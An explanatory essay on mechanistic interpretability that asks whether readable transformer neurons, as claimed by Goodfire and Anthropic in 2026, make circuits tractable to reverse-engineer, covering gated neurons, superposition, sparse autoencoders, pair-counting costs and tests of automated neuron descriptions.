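# Whether readable neurons make the circuits of transformers tractable to reverse-engineer

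## Neurons, attention and circuits in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Training sets a transformer's weights, which often number in the billions, through many small automatic adjustments, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished model follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and researchers call it reverse-engineering, as programmers do.

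Neurons are the obvious parts to start from when reverse-engineering a transformer, but after 2022 much of the field considered the neurons of language models too muddled to use and trained substitutes for them. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that neurons are far more readable than the field had thought. Their results revived the older hope of explaining what a model does by tracing how its neurons affect one another.

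### One token's path through a block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after block $i$ as

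$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention layer and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the MLP. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Texas is". At the last position, the stream starts with only the token "is", which is little help in predicting "Austin". Only attention can bring in information from other positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position up to it, then converts the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It uses these weights to average the value vectors it computes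 for the same positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two can be studied separately.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It reads the stream, which by now may hold information about both "capital" and "Texas". From this it computes the activations of thousands of neurons, then adds their combined output back to the stream. Roughly, attention gathers information and the MLPs process it, although a real model alternates between the two many times.

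The residual stream only adds together what the layers write to it. Multiplying the weights with which one layer writes by the weights with which a later layer reads therefore gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. However, the signals in the stream have to overlap, because the model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and just as many have yet to read from it.

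### The gated neuron

In older transformers a neuron took one weighted sum of the stream and passed it through a simple curve. Neurons in most current open models take two weighted sums and multiply them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for the commonest design, SwiGLU. Each neuron has a gate vector, an input vector (usually called "up") and an output vector, all of the same length as the stream's vector $x$. Its activation $h$ is

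$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds $h \times w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The output vector is fixed, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, emphasise: on every text the neuron adds the same direction, and only the amount and the sign vary.

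For large positive $g$, SiLU($g$) is almost equal to $g$. For negative $g$ it never falls below about −0.28 and soon returns towards zero. The gate therefore decides whether the neuron can fire strongly at all, and the up vector helps to set the strength and settles the sign. Some made-up values show the four possible combinations:

| Gate · x | Up · x | SiLU(gate · x) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
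| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A neuron can fire with a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. The two signs can have quite different effects, so researchers often treat each as a separate unit, called a neuron pole. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing both the neuron's up vector and its output vector leaves the model's computation unchanged.

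Trained models depend on their neurons' strong firings. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), suppressing the large positive gate values of trained SwiGLU models made them worse. Models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high values learned about equally well, so the dependence seems to be learned rather than required by the architecture.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces gated layers to Dauphin and colleagues (2017) and SwiGLU to Shazeer (2020), and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which has the same structure but a slightly different gate curve. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which divide an MLP layer into many small MLPs and send each token through only a few of them. The neurons in these small MLPs take the same form.

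Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons clear space in the crowded residual stream rather than add something new to it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* classifies gated versions of these neurons as "depletion neurons", which remove from the stream the direction that opens their gate.

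### Why single neurons are candidates for units

One can describe a vector along any set of axes, and in theory the axes the computer uses to store the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating every vector in the stream, and rotating the weights that read and write it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of axes. The same is true of the MLP's summed output, which is a vector added to the stream.

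Neuron activations are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU, a simpler function than SiLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns two neurons with the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation changes what is computed. The same reasoning applies to SwiGLU, whose gate and product also work number by number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generally reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

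Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could account for subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than MLP output coordinates to account for it equally well. Earlier comparisons between neurons and trained substitutes had used the output coordinates to represent the neurons, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

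The theory is not quite right about the stream, because its coordinates do have some special significance in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, researchers at Anthropic tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. For neurons, the more important limit is that a privileged basis only makes it reasonable to ask whether a neuron means something. Concepts may still not line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that they rarely did in large language models.

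### Circuits

Work on explaining a network through the connections between its neurons began with image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the weights between them. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features, often single neurons, and the weighted edges between them. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Curve detectors take input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, with positive weights arranged along the curve and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation.

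Arora and colleagues similarly define a circuit in a language model as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. Its edges represent causal influence. Attention patterns and gates in a transformer depend on the text, so the nodes and edges can change with the input, and a circuit found on one prompt may differ from the circuit for another.

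Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers without MLP layers, are a compact example. When a text repeats itself, these heads predict that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, a head in the first layer records at the position of "Potter" that "Harry" came before it. At the next "Harry", a head in a later layer uses that record to find the position and raises the probability of "Potter". Looking only at the later head would show where it attends but not how it finds that position.

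Reverse-engineering a model's behaviour means giving an account of the parts involved and their connections that predicts what the model will do, even when someone interferes with those parts. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They tested their account of curve detection by setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, from their understanding alone, and the result closely mimicked the originals. In language models, researchers usually intervene by ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value.

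### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to learned features

*Zoom In* also described polysemantic neurons, which became the field's main obstacle. These neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and they are an even bigger problem for understanding circuits. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine individually.

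They proposed that the cause was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. High-dimensional spaces have a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network can give each concept its own direction with only slight interference. In a 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but it stored more than two when features were rarely present, because rare features are seldom present at the same time. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

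The neuron-by-neuron approach meanwhile worked poorly on language models. Elhage and Nanda's group mostly left MLPs out of their 2021 study because they had so little success with them, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Anthropic then tried changing the architecture by using a new activation function. According to a forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis, but it may have hidden other features more deeply.

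A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) did more than any other study to settle opinion. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model not yet understood. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they suppose that four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens,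 and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, so the model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, although the two ideas often appear together.

Bricken's team turned instead to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder computes a strength for every entry,

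$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

where $x$ is now the vector of neuron activations, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ as a constant plus the sum of each entry's direction times its strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each entry is a learned feature, which researchers then use as a unit in place of a neuron. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 of them.

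One of the researchers then scored neurons and learned features for interpretability, without knowing which were which. Scores could reach 14 points, based on the rater's confidence in the interpretation, how well it fit the tokens that activate the unit, how well it fit the unit's effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could form no hypothesis.

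This is a striking gap, but it is based on one rater, 162 units and a model with a single MLP layer. The test was also strict. It sampled evenly across each unit's whole range of activation, on the grounds that many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but not at weaker ones. This is fair if the weak activations matter to the model, but the study did not establish that they do for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that, in the same year, OpenAI's automated explanation project, which he had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

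Learned features became the standard units after that. For circuits, researchers also developed the transcoder, which takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to approximate its output through a large set of sparse units. An SAE describes activations the model has already computed, whereas a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, so researchers can trace a path through it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can write to several later layers. All of these tools must be trained, and because they are approximations, they leave an error that the circuit doesn't explain.

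Later work has questioned whether the detour was necessary. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as those built from SAE features. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that its one example of superposition, a car feature spread over a set of dog neurons, was a misinterpretation, because nothing later in the network reads that combination. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a neuron's strong firings usually have only a few computational roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, revisit the field's other reasons for giving up on neurons, which were that representations seemed to change from layer to layer and that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. The number of neurons a model needs also matters for circuits. *LLMs are not already clean,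 part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them.

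## The argument from readable neurons to readable circuits

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contrasts two approaches to interpretability research. One starts from a list of concepts that a model probably represents and trains tools such as SAEs to extract them. In the other, researchers do ordinary experimental science on the network itself. They look at its neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them and "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations", with AI agents doing much of the work. Cammarata says the field gave up on studying networks directly because neurons looked hopelessly tangled. If about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, as he estimates, that reason no longer holds.

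The argument is strongest as a claim about speed. An agent that can read a neuron can form a hypothesis about what its neighbours do and test it at once by ablating neurons in the real model. It doesn't have to train a substitute model first or work out whether a result comes from the substitute's errors. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* goes further and predicts that interpretability will soon have scaling laws, so that using more computing power will predictably make models easier to understand.

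The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), describes how Cammarata's essay revisits the car feature that *Zoom In* had found spread over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata's team had agents follow gradients through this circuit and ablate parts of it, and concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs. The signal then divides between later circuits that classify cars and others that classify dogs. The agents' experiments corrected an old mistake, as Cammarata hopes such work will. But the original researchers also had labels for these neurons and knew every weight between them, and by his own account their explanation was wrong for six years.

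*Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) makes separate claims that features can be understood and that the circuits connecting them can be, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second. Olah's informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* develops the comparison between a network and a compiled program. In that comparison, labelling a neuron is like learning what one of the program's variables stands for. A programmer needs to know this, but still has to work out what the program does with the variable.

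To get from readable neurons to readable circuits, several things have to be true, and each could fail without the others:

- Individual neurons are readable.
- Only a few of them matter for any one behaviour.
- Researchers can recover the connections between those few, including connections that run through attention.
- Descriptions of the parts add up to an account of the whole.
- Experiments can show when such an account is wrong.
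- The account also holds on texts that nobody looked at while building it.

Cammarata's estimate is about the readability of individual neurons. The rest of the list needs its own evidence.

### Counting neurons and counting pairs

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, which makes 458,752 neurons. One neuron can affect another on the same token only if it is in an earlier layer. There are 496 ways to choose two layers out of 32, so the number of pairs that could be connected is

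$$\binom{32}{2} \times 14{,}336^2 = 101{,}938{,}364{,}416 \approx 1.02 \times 10^{11}$$

or about 222,000 pairs for every neuron.

The cost of labelling grows with the number of neurons, while the cost of examining interactions grows with the number of pairs. If an agent could study either a neuron or a pair for ten cents (a made-up price), labelling every neuron would cost about $46,000 and examining every pair about $10 billion. Doubling the width of every layer would double the cost of labelling and quadruple the cost of examining pairs.

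Deciding which virtual weights between neurons matter, and on which texts, is harder than calculating them. The virtual weights between two neurons come from multiplying one neuron's output vector by the other's gate and up vectors, each 4,096 numbers long. A single modern GPU could do this for every pair in less than a minute.

The number of possible connections is also larger than $10^{11}$, because the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 ways to pair a position for the earlier neuron with the same or a later position for the other one. That makes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ possible connections, and 98% of them cross between positions, so they have to go through attention heads. A neuron's label gives no information about why a head attended to one position rather than another. A gated neuron also multiplies two sums, so one earlier neuron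 may open its gate while another determines how strongly it fires. Looking at either connection alone would miss this interaction.

The argument could still hold if few neurons are needed on each token, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. inneratom-ai measured the smallest share of its neurons that a model can keep on each token, with the rest set to zero, without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. The share was 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, which is dense like Llama (every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer). The table applies this share to Llama, only as an illustration, and adds a hypothetical circuit of 200 neurons.

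| Neurons considered in Llama 3.1 8B | Number of neurons | Pairs in different layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 458,752 | 1.02 × 10¹¹ |
| 21.5% of each layer, for one token | about 98,600 | about 4.7 × 10⁹ |
| An imaginary circuit for one behaviour | 200 | at most 19,900 |

Keeping only the neurons needed on a token removes more than 95% of the pairs but leaves billions. The mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed only 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. If Llama needed the same share, it would still have about 620 million pairs. Studying one behaviour at a time reduces the number far more. An agent could examine all 19,900 pairs in the imaginary circuit for about $2,000, at ten cents each. Arora and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement suggests that at least some behaviours have small neuron circuits.

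Besides readable neurons, this reduction requires an efficient way to pick 200 neurons out of 458,752, and the combined effect of the neurons left out has to be small. The important neurons also change from text to text, so a model that is sparse on every token may still use nearly all of its neurons over a large collection of texts.

### Crowded connections and false ones

Even among a few hundred neurons, the connections may be harder to read than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a model's neurons can be free of superposition even though the residual stream that connects them is not.

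Small amounts of interference can add up. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, which is negligible for a single pair of neurons. But if 4,096 neurons write to the stream with equal strength in random directions, their accidental overlaps with the direction a later neuron reads add up to about the same effect as one neuron writing exactly in that direction. Trained weights are not random, and training presumably keeps the noise low enough for the model to work. Still, a researcher can't tell from the size of a small virtual weight whether it is noise or one of many small contributions that the model relies on.

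Labels help researchers judge which connections between neurons are plausible. A connection from a neuron for Texas to a neuron that promotes "Austin" makes sense, while one from a neuron for Korean text probably doesn't. However, choosing connections because they make sense can easily produce a convincing but false explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this risk to a well-known neuroscience demonstration from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

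Meloux and colleagues cite similar reports in which even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is a serious concern for neuron circuits because there are so many pairs of neurons to test. If a test wrongly accepted only one unconnected pair in a million, a search through all the pairs in Llama would return about 100,000 false connections. Having agents run more experiments helps only if the experiments can reject explanations, for example by checking that the same procedure finds nothing in a randomised network.

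### Systems whose parts people already knew

Knowing how every part behaves doesn't always make the whole predictable. A commenter on Olah and colleagues' essay gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. It is trivial to predict any one cell's next state, but not what a large pattern will eventually do.

The nematode *C. elegans* is a more practical comparison. It has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections. They have named each neuron and know what many respond to. Yet four decades later, nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram. It leaves out the strength of the connections and the chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, and it often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

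Researchers have much better access to a transformer than to the worm, because they have every weight, can rerun the model on exactly the same input, and can set any activation to any value. The worm is therefore weak evidence against reverse-engineering transformers, although it shows that a list of parts and connections is not enough.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a system for which they had complete data. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one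 game happened to need, but a careless researcher might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in producing it.

This is a closer parallel to neuron circuits, since disabling units and checking what they respond to are standard methods in both. A single transistor is also completely understood, but the analysis still failed. Engineers understand the chip well because they can group transistors into logic gates, gates into adders and registers, and those into a processor. The neuroscientific methods failed to recover these intermediate levels. It is an open question whether training produces similar levels in language models, and whether labels on neurons make them easier to find. Labels probably help somewhat, because knowing that a neuron fires on state names at least suggests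 which behaviours to look at, whereas knowing that a transistor is a switch doesn't indicate its place in the chip.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained networks have short descriptions. A player needs only three rules to be unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a summary for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to summarise, because much of the information in these networks is arbitrary detail about the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. Such facts don't follow from any general principle, so a working model has to store them.

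If this is right, no short account of a whole language model exists, however readable its neurons are, but there may still be short accounts of single behaviours. An explanation of how a model finds the capital of a state need not list all fifty capitals, just as an explanation of how a database works need not include its contents. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that researchers may one day understand such networks, and that a future AI might understand them even if people can't. Cammarata's agents are a modest version of that idea, though people would have to trust the agents if only agents could follow the account.

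### Potts's objection

The best-known criticism of the essay comes from Chris Potts of Stanford University. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Potts considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. The same report includes Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture.

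In October, it was fair to call much of the essay a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and its percentages for language models come from preliminary audits. That criticism has been weaker since November 10, when Tigges and colleagues published the companion paper, whose experiments could have counted against the hypothesis. They measure how many neurons a model needs, examine neurons together with their inputs and what they affect, and test whether written descriptions predict when neurons will fire.

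Potts's other point, about the underlying problems, is harder to answer. Readable neurons make one of them easier, the choice of units, because nobody has to decide how large a dictionary to train. But they don't change the number of pairs, the crowding of the residual stream, or the risk of false explanations. Cammarata accepts part of this. *Media Monitor* reports him as saying that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Better labels therefore can't settle the matter, and the reply to Potts has to rest on sparsity and on experiments with actual circuits.

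Nanda's lack of excitement also fits a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. For researchers who have made that choice, readable neurons are mainly useful if they improve results on those problems.

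Under either approach, explanations need to work on new examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts its results come from, since a theory should predict what happens in new situations. The post suggests, as a minimum test, that an explanation should be more informative about what the model will do than the prompt alone. It also proposes testing on harder material, including nonsense text, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. A neuron labelled from ordinary web text might do something else on any of these, and a circuit built from such labels would then be wrong in the cases where people most want a warning.

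### What counts as a circuit

People disagree about whether circuits are tractable partly because they use the word "circuit" differently. The forum discussion *What is a circuit?* describes two common meanings. In one, a circuit is a subgraph of the network, as in *Zoom In*, and researchers usually identify it by ablation. In the other, a circuit is a sequence of operations on features, and the network's parts matter only because they carry out those operations.

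The choice affects what would count as success. A list of 200 neurons whose removal destroys a behaviour could satisfy someone looking for a part of the network, but someone looking for operations would want to know what those neurons compute, and might accept that different neurons do it on different prompts. One participant in the discussion replied that the circuits researchers find are generally "not crisp", and doubted that circuits describe networks well enough for anyone to list them all.

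In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) ran into the same difficulty from a different starting point, the idea that circuits compete during training, somewhat as organisms do under natural selection. He found that the predictions varied greatly with how a circuit was defined, and that the obvious definitions did not seem consistent with one another. He came to see the definition as the main problem rather than a detail to fill in later.

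Neurons make it easier for research teams to compare circuits. Two teams studying the same model can identify the same neuron by its layer and number, whereas two separately trained dictionaries may divide the same activations into different features. If the teams disagree about whether a neuron belongs in a circuit, they can ablate it and compare results. They still have to agree on how large an effect counts, what value to replace the neuron's activation with, and which prompts to use. Changing any of these can change the circuit, even if the teams agree on what its neurons respond to.

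## Reading a single neuron

Reading a neuron means writing a short description that predicts which texts it fires on (its input) or what its firing does to the rest of the model (its output). Most automated methods start from the input, because recording activations over a large collection of text takes little compute and requires no theory of what the neuron is for.

### From the strongest firings to a scored description

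The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large collection of texts and keep the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. If the neurons are gated, collect separate excerpts for the positive and the negative pole.
3. Show the excerpts to a language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe what makes the neuron fire.
4. Give the description, without any activations, to another model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new texts. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the description's score.

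OpenAI's 2023 project worked this way, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. It studied GPT-2 XL, an older model whose neurons aren't gated, so it didn't need the second step. The 1.7% that Cammarata recalls was the share of the model's 307,200 neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for about half of the variation in activation. This measure was generous because the test texts included excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. On random text alone, about 0.2% of neurons passed the same threshold.

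In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce made the procedure efficient enough to run on every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. They cut a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text into excerpts of under a hundred tokens. For each pole, they gave the explainer 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the strongest activations, with the activating tokens marked. The explainer generated 25 descriptions, and the team kept the highest-scoring one. Scoring that many candidates with a large general-purpose model would have been too slow, so they trained a small Llama model only to simulate neurons.

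Sampling many descriptions helps because single guesses are often poor. One neuron in Llama's last layer fired on a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian. One sampled description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", fits some of the excerpts but scored 0.01. Another, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The other three descriptions that Choi and colleagues show for this neuron scored below 0.3.

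Explaining a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also matters. Another of their neurons fires negatively on texts about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and positively on the word "eastern" and mentions of the east coast. An explainer given both sets together might have described the neuron as "American regions" and missed that positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions.

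The process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all 458,752. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the automated method, because its descriptions were selected by this kind of score, while the people weren't writing for a simulator. A correlation of 0.61 also means that the typical description explains only about 37% of the variation in activation.

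Even a description with a high score can miss most of the tokens on which a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on one token, 2 on three others and 0 on six more. A description that predicts 10 on the first token and 0 everywhere else has a correlation of 0.95 with the real activations, but misses three of the four tokens on which the neuron fires. The Transluce test adds to this effect because it scores each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones.

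This may be a particular problem for circuits. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attribution for a behaviour sometimes have activations outside the top range that their descriptions cover. Someone tracing a circuit could then take a description that is accurate for a neuron's strongest activations and apply it to a moderate activation that has another cause.

### Early evidence against descriptions

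Many researchers distrust neuron descriptions, even those that look convincing, because of two older studies. In one, from 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, an early transformer. A unit's top sentences in one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset often shared a different, equally obvious one. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion. Any dataset covers only some of the texts a model can handle, so the strongest examples in it may show only part of what the unit responds to.

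Their units were coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, which are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to MLP neurons. We have less reason to expect such units to mean anything on their own, so the result shouldn't be applied to neurons unchanged. But the problem with datasets applies to both, and Shone and Dunlap list it among the observations that turned the field away from neurons. A larger and more varied dataset reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. testingthewaters would like to see neuron results on system prompts and on "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely. Neither is common on ordinary web pages.

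In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. They also tested whether the neuron carried the described concept in the model's computation, by changing its activation and looking for the matching change in behaviour. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no matching effect on behaviour.

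A description can fail the causal test because it is wrong, or because the neuron does little on its own when many others carry the same information. The second case is less of a problem for reverse-engineering, since a circuit can contain many neurons that each contribute a little. But the study showed that a good simulation score is poor evidence that the model uses a neuron the way its description suggests.

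### Goodfire's modes

Tigges and colleagues characterised neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, primarily by their causal role in the computation and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts on which they fire. For a given firing, they trace which upstream neurons drove it and which downstream neurons used it, which gives a small subcircuit centred on the neuron. They then cluster these subcircuits, so that firings with similar causes and effects fall into one mode.

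This can raise or lower the count of a neuron's meanings. A neuron that fires on both ski resorts and state senators would be polysemantic if judged by its texts. But it has one mode if the same upstream neurons for Colorado drive it in both cases and the same downstream neurons respond. Similar-looking texts can also belong to different modes if the neuron fires on them for different reasons.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the great majority of their causal effect. The others have a small number of modes that matter. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic even by this standard.

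Any clustering method will produce clusters, and a coarse enough setting will put everything into one. The study therefore uses random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes small amounts of many neurons, so if neurons are natural units, their firings should fall into fewer and more coherent modes than those of a random direction. If random directions had equally few and coherent modes, the result would come from the clustering method.

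The analysis also describes each neuron through its neighbours, whose meanings depend on their own neighbours. Tracing needs only numbers and clustering can be done without labels, so this dependence doesn't make the method viciously circular. But describing a mode in words, such as "fires when the text is about Colorado", relies on reading the neighbours correctly, so errors could spread from one description to the next.

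### What the tests of the descriptions establish

Goodfire used AI agents to write the descriptions. Transluce's explainer saw a fixed set of excerpts, but an agent can run experiments. For example, it can write a new text, check whether the neuron fires, and revise its hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to other models and tested what those models could do with them.

In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time at telling passages that fire the neuron from random text. This rules out descriptions that are empty or plainly wrong, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are precise, because random text is an easy comparison. If the Colorado neuron were described as firing on western states in general, the judge would probably do almost as well, since few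 random passages mention Utah or Wyoming either. Passages that almost fit the description would make a harder test.

The accuracy also wouldn't be enough to find where a rarely active neuron fires in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires and 4,995 on which it doesn't, so about 98% of its positive predictions would be wrong.

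The simulation test is closer to what a circuit explanation needs. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss. Tigges and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with ones that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description alone, then measured how much of the increase this undid. In the high-activation range, the simulated activations undid 73% of the increase that the best possible replacement could have undone.

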